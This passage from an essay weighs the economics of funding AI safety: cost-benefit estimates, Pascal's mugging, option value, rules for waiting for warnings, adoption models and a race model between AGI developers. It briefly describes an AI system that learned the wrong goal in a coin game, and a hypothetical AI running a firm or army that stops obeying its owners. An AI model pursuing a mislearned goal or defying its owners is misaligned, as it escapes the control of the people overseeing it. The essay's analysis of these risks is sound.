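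A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude), a 2025 forum post by Impatient_Longtermist, objected that the best charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. $10 billion would therefore save two million people, if the charities could absorb so much money. With the same money, the AI programme in the worked case would save 34,000 Americans in expectation, at about $294,000 each. If all eight billion people are counted, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation at $12,500 each, which is still more expensive than the charities but no longer absurdly so. Impatient_Longtermist replied that the $10 million figure is meant for governments, which already use it to decide what to spend on their own citizens' safety. That seems a fair answer for a government, but less so for a donor who can send money anywhere.

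### What economists have recommended

Shulman and Thornley apply the same method to the combined risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war), they calculate that the risk of such a catastrophe is about 1.85% per decade. This gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in one over ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

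They propose measures costing less than $400 billion over a decade, mostly for defences against pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. They assume that together these measures would lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Using a low value of life ($7 million) and a high discount rate (7% a year, which roughly halves a benefit that arrives in ten years), they estimate the benefit at $646 billion or more. Under the assumptions they find more reasonable, it exceeds $8 trillion.

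The 0.1-point figure is the weakest part of the argument. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit everything now known about this one, and to accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may be, but it is still a judgement rather than a measurement. The result for the whole set of measures also does not necessarily hold for the AI measures alone. Much of the spending on pandemics would pay for itself against diseases like Covid-19, whose frequency people can estimate from history. AGI has no comparable history, and Shulman and Thornley describe their AI estimates as the most speculative of the three.

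In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a disease that killed around 0.3% of the people at risk. He doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. That would justify spending about 5% of income a year for twenty years, provided the money removed the whole risk.

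Jones then builds a model in which spending can remove only part of the risk. In his main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over the next decade, and no amount of spending can eliminate more than half of that. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The optimal amount in this case is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, in which the optimal share averaged 8.1%. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too low or too hard to reduce. It was also zero when he lowered the risk in the main case to 0.1% and changed nothing else.

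The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with Jones's own value of life. Spending that share for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $33,000, so the programme costs about four times as much as it is worth. This appears to be because the model calculates the total a person would pay as a multiple of one year's income, then treats the result as a share of every year's income for a decade. Jones's simpler calculation avoids this problem by dividing the total by the number of years, but it leaves out how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

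That omission could reverse the result. If spending an entire year's GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, spending $10 billion removes about 0.01% of it, a thousandth of what the worked case assumed. With p at 0.1%, the benefit drops from $340 billion to about $340 million, far less than the programme's $10 billion cost, and the benefit is still less than the cost with p at 1%. To break even with p at 0.1%, the programme would have to remove about 0.3% of the risk.

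Nobody has measured e, so both 10% and 0.01% are guesses. Jones's guess is probably too low for the first few billion dollars, because his formula makes the first dollar hardly more useful than the billionth. Shulman and Thornley expect returns to fall steeply as spending rises, since governments and donors would fund the best projects first. They estimate that less than $100 million a year is spent on catastrophic risk from AI. If they are right about returns, spending $10 billion could be justified even if spending 15.8% of GDP is not.

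Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and that even a 1% probability would justify action on a large economic scale. In slides for an August 2025 talk, he called $100 billion "straightforward to justify", then asked which strategies would effectively reduce the risk. Until someone answers that question, his confidence in that figure seems premature.

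### Is a 1% chance enough?

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues, with almost no arithmetic, that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautions, though he leaves open what the precautions should be. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a few years at 1% or more. He thinks the stakes are so high that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive superintelligence, and that people could gradually lose control of their future even if AI advances without sudden jumps. He also holds that societies should not neglect credible near-term risks of extinction or disempowerment. In his view, a risk easily counts as credible if a technology that humanity might not survive has a 1% chance of arriving within a decade.

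His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so it is larger than p. Someone can also lack confidence that humanity would survive and still think that it very probably would. If the technology would have a 10% chance of causing catastrophe once it arrived, his minimum of 1% makes p 0.1%. This is the worked case, in which a $10 billion programme is worthwhile if it removes more than 0.3% of the risk. His argument therefore supports some precautions and not others, and we can't tell from it which ones.

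A commenter called fergusq rejected both the 1% and the conclusion, objecting that no single decade deserves as much as 1% without evidence. Chappell replied that the present decade does stand out, because AI has progressed in ways that surprised almost everyone and a fair number of experts take the possibility seriously. He expected this decade to rank among the fifty greatest periods of breakthrough in computer science before superintelligence. But rapid early progress in a field can precede a very long wait. The commenter, who was not persuaded, recalled that Ada Lovelace had warned against exaggerated ideas of Charles Babbage's computer in 1843, a century before anyone built a general-purpose electronic one.

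Another participant, David Mathers, tried to put numbers on the disagreement, starting from a 25% chance of AGI in the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is 2.5% per decade. Dividing the coming decade's share by five leaves 0.5%, which he thought was still worth worrying about, though he added that 25% might be far too high. If AGI would bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, 0.5% gives a p of one in 2,000, well above the worked case's break-even point of one in 34,000. For the programme to fail on this ground alone, the chance of AGI in the decade would have to be below one in 3,400. Someone certain that AGI will come eventually would have to spread its arrival evenly over more than 34,000 years to get a figure that low.

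Yarrow Bouchard objected that such probabilities are unfalsifiable. If AGI has not appeared in ten years, someone who gave it a 2% chance can say they were right, and so can someone who gave it 0.002%. This is true, and it's a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know which figure is correct, but it doesn't favour the lower one.

The first objection fergusq raised to the conclusion was that AI risk is not neglected. Companies, universities and some governments already work on it, so extra money achieves less. Impatient_Longtermist put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million, far less than the $10 billion in the worked case. But that figure is a rough estimate from a post written with AI assistance, and it is already dated. It also depends on what counts as safety work, since much of what companies do to make their products reliable may help too.

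The remaining objection is that nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist. This implies that e is close to zero, and as the comparison with Jones showed, a small enough e can make the programme not worthwhile even when p is fairly high. Shulman and Thornley describe findings that suggest some useful research is already possible. Researchers trained a system to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system still played competently but headed for the right-hand end, which showed that it had learned a different goal from the one they intended. It is unknown whether methods for preventing such mistakes in today's systems would work on AGI.

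Mathers noticed that the commenter's objections depend on the same belief, that today's technology has little to do with AGI. If that belief is wrong, AGI could come sooner and current safety research is more likely to be useful. In the calculation, e should describe how much the programme would help if AGI did arrive within the period, and in those cases AGI is disproportionately likely to have grown out of existing methods. A person can therefore think present research is probably irrelevant and still expect it to help in the cases that make up most of p.

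### Pascal's mugging

Some critics suspect a trick in any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. The trick is usually named after Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, which Bostrom (2009) developed into a dialogue, also titled *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie. But he always chooses the option with the highest expected utility (the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability), and he thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good.

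Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger is telling the truth. The expected gain is then 100 happy days, which he values far more than his wallet, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more doubtful, the mugger could easily have promised more, because no evidence limits the size of the promise.

Yudkowsky wrote that he would sooner question his own grasp of rationality than pay. Bradley Monton (2019) generalises from such cases in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, arguing that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He also relies on the St Petersburg game, in which a casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and doubles the prize for every tail. The expected prize is infinite, so someone who maximises expected winnings would pay everything they own to play, and would very probably be ruined. According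 to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities to solve this puzzle in 1714.

Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* gives a different reason for a similar rule. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of one in 10 quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, so a decision that depends on the difference has no basis in evidence.

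The simplest rule, which ignores any outcome below a fixed probability, does not work. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a randomly chosen whole number of dollars, from a loss of one dollar up to some very large sum. If the largest prize is $2 million, each possible payment has a chance of about one in two million. A rule that ignores chances below one in a million would then ignore every payment and value the game at nothing, although it pays $1 million on average. Pruss proposes amending the rule rather than abandoning it. The same problem could arise with AI if someone divided catastrophe into so many separate scenarios, by year and by cause, that each was unlikely enough to ignore. A workable rule needs a way to decide which possibilities to count together.

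An argument by small steps reveals deeper difficulties. A 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives seems better than saving 1,000 for certain. Reducing that chance by a further 1% of its value to save ten times as many lives seems better still. After about 1,400 such steps, the chance is below one in a million and the number of lives is unimaginably large. Someone who accepts each step, and who thinks that "better than" carries over from one step to the next, must prefer this tiny chance to saving the original 1,000 for certain. Philosophers call that conclusion fanaticism, and *Tiny probabilities of great value* presents an argument of this kind for it.

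*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, describes three responses. One is to accept the conclusion, which they call recklessness. Another is timidity, which means refusing at some step to accept a very slightly lower chance of success in exchange for a vastly greater benefit. The third is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible and show that each leads to further problems. Hayden Wilkinson defended fanaticism in 2022 partly because every way of rejecting it has problems like these. Ignoring tiny probabilities is a form of timidity, so Monton's rule has these problems too.

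A decision about AGI may not require solving these puzzles, because the published estimates are far above the range in which they arise. The median superforecaster, for example, gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Assuming a 10% chance of catastrophe given AGI, the sceptic who gave AGI less than a 0.1% chance by 2032 could still accept a chance of nearly one in 10,000 that AGI causes a catastrophe by then. Even that is about a trillion times the chance that Pascal gives the mugger. It is also close to an American's annual risk of dying on the roads, which is about one in 8,000, or 41,000 deaths a year. People who ignored every risk of that size would have no reason to wear a seatbelt.

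Some superforecasters gave probabilities close enough to zero for Monton's rule to matter, and anyone who is sure that AGI is impossible will set p to zero without needing a rule. Both groups disagree with everyone else about the evidence, and decision theory won't resolve that disagreement.

### The danger and one's own effect on it

The charge of Pascal's mugging is stronger against individual efforts. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* is set in a pub, where a stranger asks Pascal's descendant to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about how large humanity's future could be and to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than to magic. In this story, the danger to humanity can be real even though the chance that one pint averts it is absurdly small.

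In the worked case, the whole programme has a probability of p × e, or one in 10,000, of preventing catastrophe. If it employs researchers at $500,000 a year each, $10 billion pays for 20,000 years of their work. If the programme's chance of success is divided equally across its spending, each year of work has about a one in 200 million chance of making the difference, and a $100 donation has a one in a trillion chance. Under a rule that ignored anything below one in a billion, the researcher's work would count but the donation would not, even though the programme might be funded entirely by such donations.

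The EA Forum's article *Pascal's mugging* compares work on such risks to voting. A single vote almost never decides a national election, but few people think voters are being mugged. The comparison suggests testing such cases by asking what would happen if everyone in the same position acted the same way. Enough voters decide an election, and enough donors pay for a programme that removes a noticeable part of a noticeable risk. But if a million people gave their wallets to Bostrom's mugger, the chance of receiving the promised days of life would still be negligible.

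AI safety work passes this test only if e is reasonably large for the programme as a whole, however high p is. If a project had a one in a trillion chance of averting even a likely catastrophe, its supporters could justify it only by making L enormous, for instance by counting everyone who might live over the next billion years. They could then answer every doubt about whether the project works by pointing to a larger future, much as the mugger answers doubt with a larger promise.

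Shulman and Thornley avoid this by leaving future generations out of their main calculation. They argue that a government that gave those generations overwhelming weight would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would not accept it. About 80% of the American life-years their measures would save belong to people already alive, and on their figures those people's interests alone would justify the $400 billion. Leaving out future generations also keeps the break-even probability in the worked case at one in 34,000. If L were a million times larger, it would fall to one in 34 billion, far smaller than anyone can estimate.

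## When does waiting for evidence pay?

The calculations so far compared acting now with never acting, and left out the option of holding the money back until a warning comes.

### Robin Hanson's reasons

The economist Robin Hanson would tolerate small groups studying AI risk but would leave most of the work until later. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview recorded in September 2019, he said that AI would be a big part of the world when it arrived and would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he denied that the time had come.

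Hanson expects people to know more later. In 2019 nobody knew how advanced AI systems would be designed, how people would buy them, or how they would fit into the economy. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for today's problems, such as nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. However hard they worked, it is difficult to see what they could have produced that anyone would use now.

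Waiting would also leave more money to spend on AI risk. In his 2022 essay *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues that money invested now will buy far more analysis later than it would today. At a return of 5% a year after inflation, $10 billion grows to almost $20 billion in 14 years.

Hanson also thinks that useful safety work needs a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear power plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst, a particular strut broke, or both, and then change the design. They guard against many failures that never happen, so Hanson accepts that people can prepare for problems they have not seen. But the engineers work from a plan of the plant, and he thinks people almost never do this kind of work well for a system they can describe only in the abstract.

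People deal with most technologies' problems as they appear. Cars crash often, but each crash harms few people, so engineers can study crashes before deciding how to prevent them. Hanson expects AI to develop similarly, with many competing suppliers gradually improving their systems. If an AI that scheduled a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to passengers, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI that ran a whole firm or an army could do more damage if it stopped obeying its owners, but people have long experience with human managers and generals who try to do the same. Hanson would rely on competition, the usual safeguards against coups, and liability insurance.

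Some of Hanson's reasons are weaker now than when he gave them. The comparison with the year 1000 shows that starting a thousand years ahead is too early, but it doesn't show that starting twenty years ahead is. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. The expert panel's answers in 2026 imply very roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and anyone who accepts those answers needs a different argument for waiting. Researchers also have concrete systems to study now, though Hanson's point about design still matters if AGI will be built quite differently from those systems, as LeCun expects. Liability insurance works for cars and planes because insurers can pay for the damage, but no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

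Even Hanson's plan requires some work today. He said every problem needs a few people who understand it well enough to judge when to work on it. A dozen or a hundred might be enough, and they could set up a system to track progress and tell everyone else when to start. He would also accept early work if some early choice had unusual influence over what followed, or if AGI might arrive too suddenly for anyone to respond, which he thought unlikely.

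### Option value

Hanson expects to know more later. Economists have a related concept called option value, which is what someone gains by keeping a choice open until they know more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced a version of it for decisions about developing wild land.

Suppose a road through a forest would bring benefits worth $120 million. The forest's value to future generations is uncertain, but $40 million and $180 million seem equally likely. The average is $110 million, so a planner who works with averages will build the road, for an expected gain of $10 million. But suppose a survey due next year will show which figure is right. A planner who waits can build only if the forest turns out to be worth $40 million, for a gain of $80 million. Ignoring the loss of a year's traffic, the expected gain from waiting is $40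 million, which is $30 million more than from building at once.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied the real case of a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are risk-neutral.

Waiting is worthwhile only when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse, and the delay will bring new information. If the planner could cheaply restore the forest, there would be no need to wait for the survey. If no survey were coming, waiting a year would only delay the road. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this benefit quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

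The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in a 1994 book. A company that builds a factory for a new product can't recover the money if the product fails. If next year's sales figures will show whether there is a market, the company may do better to wait, even if it expects to make a profit by building now. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how Dixit and Pindyck's idea is related to the earlier one.

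Someone who agrees with Hanson can compare AI safety research to the factory, because nobody can recover the money and researchers' time if AGI turns out to be harmless or very distant. Someone who worries about AI can compare it to the forest instead, since humanity's future can't be restored once it is lost.

### Sunk costs and irreversible harm

Irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to wait for evidence, because both acting and waiting can have irreversible consequences. The OECD notes that a policy can commit people to costs they can't recover as well as prevent losses they can't repair. A town considering a flood barrier has a reason to wait, because it can't get the money back if the sea stays calm, but it also has a reason to build, because it can't undo a flood.

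Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, analysed how the prospect of better science should affect prevention today, when people are using something that may do damage later. According to Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, one common reading of the precautionary principle suggests that expected scientific progress should not justify delaying preventive measures. Elsewhere, however, they agree that the value of staying flexible can support precaution but think it is a weak economic basis on its own, because uncertainty about the future also affects decisions in other ways. For instance, people who face a more uncertain future may want to save more for it.

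Unlike a catastrophe, a research programme can also be stopped partway through. If a programme costs $1 billion a year for ten years, a government can cancel it after two years of reassuring news, having wasted $2 billion rather than $10 billion. Counting the whole cost as lost on the first day therefore exaggerates the case for waiting, though less so for an international agency or a treaty, which achieves little until it is complete.

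### A rule for waiting

The quantities defined in the first section are enough to work out when waiting is better. Here q is the probability that a timely warning comes if the danger is real. We first assume that a programme would work equally well whether it began now or after the warning.

Someone who acts now pays c whatever happens and prevents an expected loss of p × e × L. The expected net benefit is

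peL − c.

Someone who waits pays only if the danger is real and a timely warning comes, which has a probability of pq. The programme then prevents a loss of eL at a cost of c, so the expected net benefit of waiting is

pq(eL − c).

Waiting is better when the second expression is larger than the first, and rearranging gives

c(1 − pq) > p(1 − q)eL.

The left-hand side is what waiting saves on average, the cost of the programme multiplied by the probability that no warning ever comes. The right-hand side is what waiting loses on average, because the danger may be real and arrive without timely warning.

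In the previous section's worked case, p was one in 1,000, e was 0.1, L was $3.4 quadrillion, and c was $10 billion. Acting now had an expected net benefit of $330 billion. If q, the chance that a warning comes in time, is 0.9, waiting has an expected net benefit of about $306 billion. Waiting nearly always saves the $10 billion, but the one-in-ten chance that no warning comes in time reduces the expected benefit by about $34 billion. Waiting is better only if q is above about 0.97.

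The required value of q depends heavily on p:

| p | Waiting is better if q is above |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.997 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 1 in 100,000 | any value |

In the last row, the programme costs more than the loss it would prevent, so acting now isn't worthwhile even if no warning will ever come. The same is true in the worked case if the programme removes only 0.01% of the risk, which follows from Jones's formula. Waiting can therefore be justified without any confidence in warnings if the probability is low enough or the programme is ineffective enough. At the probabilities in the first two rows, people who want to wait must either be very confident that a warning will come in time or think that early work achieves very little.

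Hanson would say that late work will be better than early work, because researchers will know what they are dealing with and have more money. Suppose that there is only enough money for one programme, and that starting it after a warning would remove 20% of the risk rather than 10%, for the same price. Acting now still has an expected net benefit of $330 billion, but the expected net benefit of waiting becomes about $680 billion multiplied by q, the probability of a warning. Waiting is better if q is above about 0.49, so someone who thinks a warning is slightly more likely than not should wait.

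The result changes again if there is enough money for both programmes. Early work is then worthwhile if it prevents more than $10 billion in expected losses, the amount it costs, and it can do so by protecting people when no timely warning comes. Suppose early work is useless whenever a warning does come, because the better programme replaces it completely. It still prevents an expected loss of $340 billion × (1 − q), which exceeds its cost until q reaches about 0.97. If early work also helped a little after a warning, for instance by training the people who ran the later programme, it could be worthwhile at any value of q.

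Hanson's advice therefore makes most sense for someone with a fixed sum, such as a foundation that can spend its endowment only once. But a government with convincing evidence of an approaching catastrophe would be unlikely to refuse to spend $10 billion because it had spent the same amount years earlier. Skilled researchers are harder to find than money, but early work doesn't use them up.

Late work could also be less effective than early work, because designers may find a system easy to change before millions of people depend on it and very hard to change afterwards. In the worked case, if a late programme would remove only half as much risk as an early one, waiting is the worse choice even if a warning is certain.

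The rule leaves out false alarms, which would sometimes lead people who wait to pay for a programme they don't need. It also leaves out any harm from early action. If carrying out the programme in the worked case also did $50 billion of damage, waiting would be better once q was above about 0.82. The rule also ignores discounting. If the danger and any warning were both twenty years away, a discount rate of 5% a year would lower the required q from 0.97 to about 0.92. Hanson also worries that early alarms could make people ignore later ones, in which case early action would itself reduce q.

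In the worked case, each percentage point that monitoring adds to q raises the expected benefit of waiting by about $3.4 billion. Hanson's dozen experts and tracking system would cost far less than that, so a serious plan to wait should include generous spending on measuring what AI systems can do.

### Learning about a technology while adopting it

The rule assumes that a government chooses how much to spend but doesn't influence AI itself. But governments can also influence how fast people adopt AI, and then the irreversible step may be using the technology. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that will make it richer but may prove very harmful.

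Their model economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. A planner should let a sector switch when its extra output this year exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster this year times the chance that the sector can't switch back times the size of the lasting loss.

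In their numerical example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and if it is dangerous, the disaster comes after twenty years on average. Half of the sectors that have switched to it cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. After twenty years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after forty years it falls to about 3%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take about forty years.

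Most adoption happens late. With these figures, the model's formula gives no adoption for the first 18 years, 3% of sectors after 20, 29% after 30 and 78% after 40. The first sectors wait so long partly because both technologies start at the same quality in the example, so switching early brings little gain. If the new technology started 20% better, the first sectors would switch after about three years, but the last would still wait about 35.

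A technology that improves faster should sometimes spread more slowly. When Acemoglu and Lensman raise the new technology's rate of improvement from 2.6% to 3.8% a year, full adoption in their model takes almost sixty years instead of forty. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster, so faster improvement increases the possible loss. It also shifts more of the benefits into the distant future, and a few years' delay has little effect on those benefits. The result holds only when the damage is large compared with the technology's output; otherwise, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

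Private firms in the model bear only part of the damage, so they adopt the technology too quickly. They wait for some evidence, but less than society needs.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) reaches a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He assumes that harms appear only when people use the technology, and that wider use makes them more likely to appear. If so, a society that waits to adopt the technology learns nothing about its harms.

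An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose full adoption brings $1 billion of benefits in each of two periods, but a harmful technology also does $3 billion of damage in each. A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt the technology if its chance of being harmful were below one in three. Now suppose that one period of full use reveals the truth, and that the planner can then withdraw the technology. If the chance of harm is 40%, the planner expects to lose $0.2 billion in the first period. But there is a 60% chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining $1 billion in the second, so the expected gain over both periods is $0.4 billion. Adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below 50%. (Gans's 2024 draft prints a higher limit because a formula has a wrong sign.)

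If the planner can't withdraw the technology, adopting it more widely lets the planner learn more but also leaves more damage in place if it proves harmful. The best choice may then be partial adoption, even for a planner who would otherwise adopt fully or not at all. With the same figures and a 30% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt fully at once, but one who can learn from use should adopt the technology only 58% of the way in the first period. With a 35% chance of harm, a planner who could learn nothing wouldn't adopt it at all, while one who can learn should go 46% of the way.

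Gans also considers what he calls lab learning, in which researchers can discover harms without putting the technology into general use. If people can withdraw the technology later, lab learning doesn't affect how much of it they should adopt at first. If they can't, an optimist should slow down and wait for the results. Acemoglu and Lensman reach this conclusion too, and Gans attributes his disagreement with them to their assumption that time brings information whether or not anyone adopts the technology. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest future research on trying a technology in a few sectors.

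Environmental economists had faced the same question decades earlier. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. In the forest example, surveyors can work without felling any trees. If the planner could discover how the road would affect wildlife only by building its first mile, they would learn nothing about this by leaving the forest untouched.

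Which assumption fits AI depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, gives the replacement of workers as an example of an effect that is hard to judge without real-world use. Gans thinks laboratory tests work better for drugs and building materials, which behave similarly inside and outside the laboratory, than for harms that depend on how millions of people respond.

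His paper is mainly about harms such as unemployment, misinformation and cyber-attacks, and he associates catastrophic risk with AGI rather than with the AI of the time. A society can learn from a wave of misinformation and change its rules, but if it permanently lost control of its AI systems, it would be too late to withdraw them. His argument is a good reason to use systems whose failures people can reverse, but it gives little support for releasing AGI to find out whether people can control it.

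Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats each year without a disaster as reassuring because a dangerous technology could have caused one that year. This assumption fits AGI poorly if only very capable AI can cause a catastrophe, because twenty quiet years with weaker systems would then provide little evidence about what will happen when the capable ones arrive. People who wait would learn more from testing how systems behave as they become more capable than from counting years without a disaster.

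Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. Wider use and the passage of time each bring information, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. The technology is irreversible in their model too, so a developer who expands slowly can still stop at a lower level if bad news comes. They propose a cap on the speed of expansion, adjusted as evidence comes in, as one way to get some of the benefit of experience without giving up that option. They also mention that going slowly gives people time to develop safeguards, a benefit that doesn't depend on learning.

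Gans suggests two other ways to prepare for bad news. The first is to fund neglected kinds of AI design now, because if the dominant kind proves harmful, it may by then be so far ahead of the alternatives that switching is very difficult. The second is to invest in regulators who could respond quickly. Both would cost money before anyone had evidence of harm. Both would also raise q in the waiting rule, because a prepared government might be able to act on a warning that would come too late for an unprepared one.

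### Waiting while a rival does not

An option to wait is useful only if it stays open. The forest planner can wait for the survey because nobody else is about to build the road. Two companies or countries racing to build AGI may not have that freedom. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how such a race can remove a developer's reason to wait, no matter how large the catastrophe might be.

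Tan imagines two developers who could each deploy AGI. Deploying it costs I. It is safe with probability π, in which case the first to deploy wins a prize worth V and the other gets nothing. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

- for the developer who goes first, πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the developer who holds back, −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines because holding back doesn't protect a developer from a rival's mistake. The loss therefore cancels out when the developer compares the two, and going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

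Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $100 trillion. Going first is better than holding back if the prize is worth more than about $111 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize exceeds about $11.2 trillion. Between those two figures, which Tan calls the "suicide region", each developer rushes to deploy even though it expects to end up worse off than if neither had. If the catastrophe were ten times as costly, the upper figure would rise to about $111 trillion and the lower one wouldn't change, so the greater danger would widen the range without discouraging either developer.

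This differs from the standard account of nuclear deterrence, in which a country that refrains from a first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy also refrains. Its leaders therefore have more reason to hold back when a war would be more destructive. In Tan's race, if one developer holds back, the other still takes the same risk.

Developers who trust themselves more than their rivals have an even stronger reason to hurry. If a developer thinks its AGI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only an 85% chance, going first seems to reduce the probability of catastrophe by five percentage points. With the figures above, that reduction is worth $5 trillion, enough to justify deployment even if the prize were worth nothing. Both developers can believe this about each other, although they can't both be right. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by several heads of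 AI companies, who have said that they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

The size of the catastrophe cancels out only under the strong assumption that if one developer holds back, the other is certain to deploy and take the same risk. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that neither deploys if the first holds back. Holding back then avoids a tenth of the expected cost of catastrophe, or $1 trillion, and going first is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds about $1.2 trillion instead of $111 billion. Even a 1% chance that the rival will also hold back doubles the required prize to about $222 billion.

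Other models of rivalry allow more restraint. Tan describes earlier work by Helen Weeds in which great uncertainty can make both competitors delay, like marathon runners who watch each other and put off the sprint. He also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries can settle into cooperation if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes countries that have not yet begun to race, while his describes the final stage of a race, when each side expects the other to press on. If both models are right, the danger can lead rivals to cooperate early on but stops having this effect as the race nears its end.

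Rivalry doesn't have to stop a government from funding research before a warning comes, and it makes waiting riskier. A warning counts as timely only if the response to it works. Two developers might both see convincing evidence of danger and deploy anyway because neither trusts the other to stop. An estimate of q that considers only whether the evidence will appear is therefore too high.

Tan proposes changing what the developers stand to gain or lose. If the developer who came second received a quarter of the prize, the prize would have to be worth twice as much to make going first worthwhile. If each received half, there would be no reason to be first. Making developers liable for unsafe deployment could also work, but he calculates that the liability would have to be as large as the combined harm to both. No court could collect it after an existential catastrophe, so it would have to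 deter developers beforehand. Either arrangement would have to bind both developers before one of them was ready to deploy.

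## How early must preparation start?

Rival developers would need more than a week to negotiate a binding agreement, as would researchers to learn how to control a new kind of machine. A preparation's lead time is the time from the decision to begin until the preparation protects anyone. A warning is timely only if it comes at least that long before the danger, so a long lead time lowers q.

### An asteroid due in 2069

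Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, answered Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He asked whether people who detected a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution. He thought they would start at once, because nobody could predict how long the work would take. When to worry about a serious problem therefore depends on both when it will occur and how long people need to prepare.

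Russell also thought that Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars overlooked the huge resources companies are putting into more capable AI, since nobody is making a similar effort to move billions of people to Mars. He thought AI development was more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, eat or drink there.

Uncertainty about the lead time is a strong reason to start early. Suppose that stopping the asteroid will take either five years or thirty, with equal probability. A project that began seventeen and a half years before the impact, the average of the two, would have a 50% chance of failing. A project that began thirty years before, in 2039, would succeed in either case, and at worst its defences would be ready 25 years early. Russell argues for starting even sooner because nobody knows the upper limit on how long the work will take.

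The asteroid comparison is less helpful on timing, because astronomers would know that the asteroid was coming, when it would arrive, and roughly what to do about it, and nobody knows any of this about AGI. AGI could arrive well before 2069, which is a reason to hurry, or centuries later, in which case a defence built now might be useless by the time anyone needed it. A closer comparison would be an asteroid with a small chance of striking each year.

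### One chance in 200

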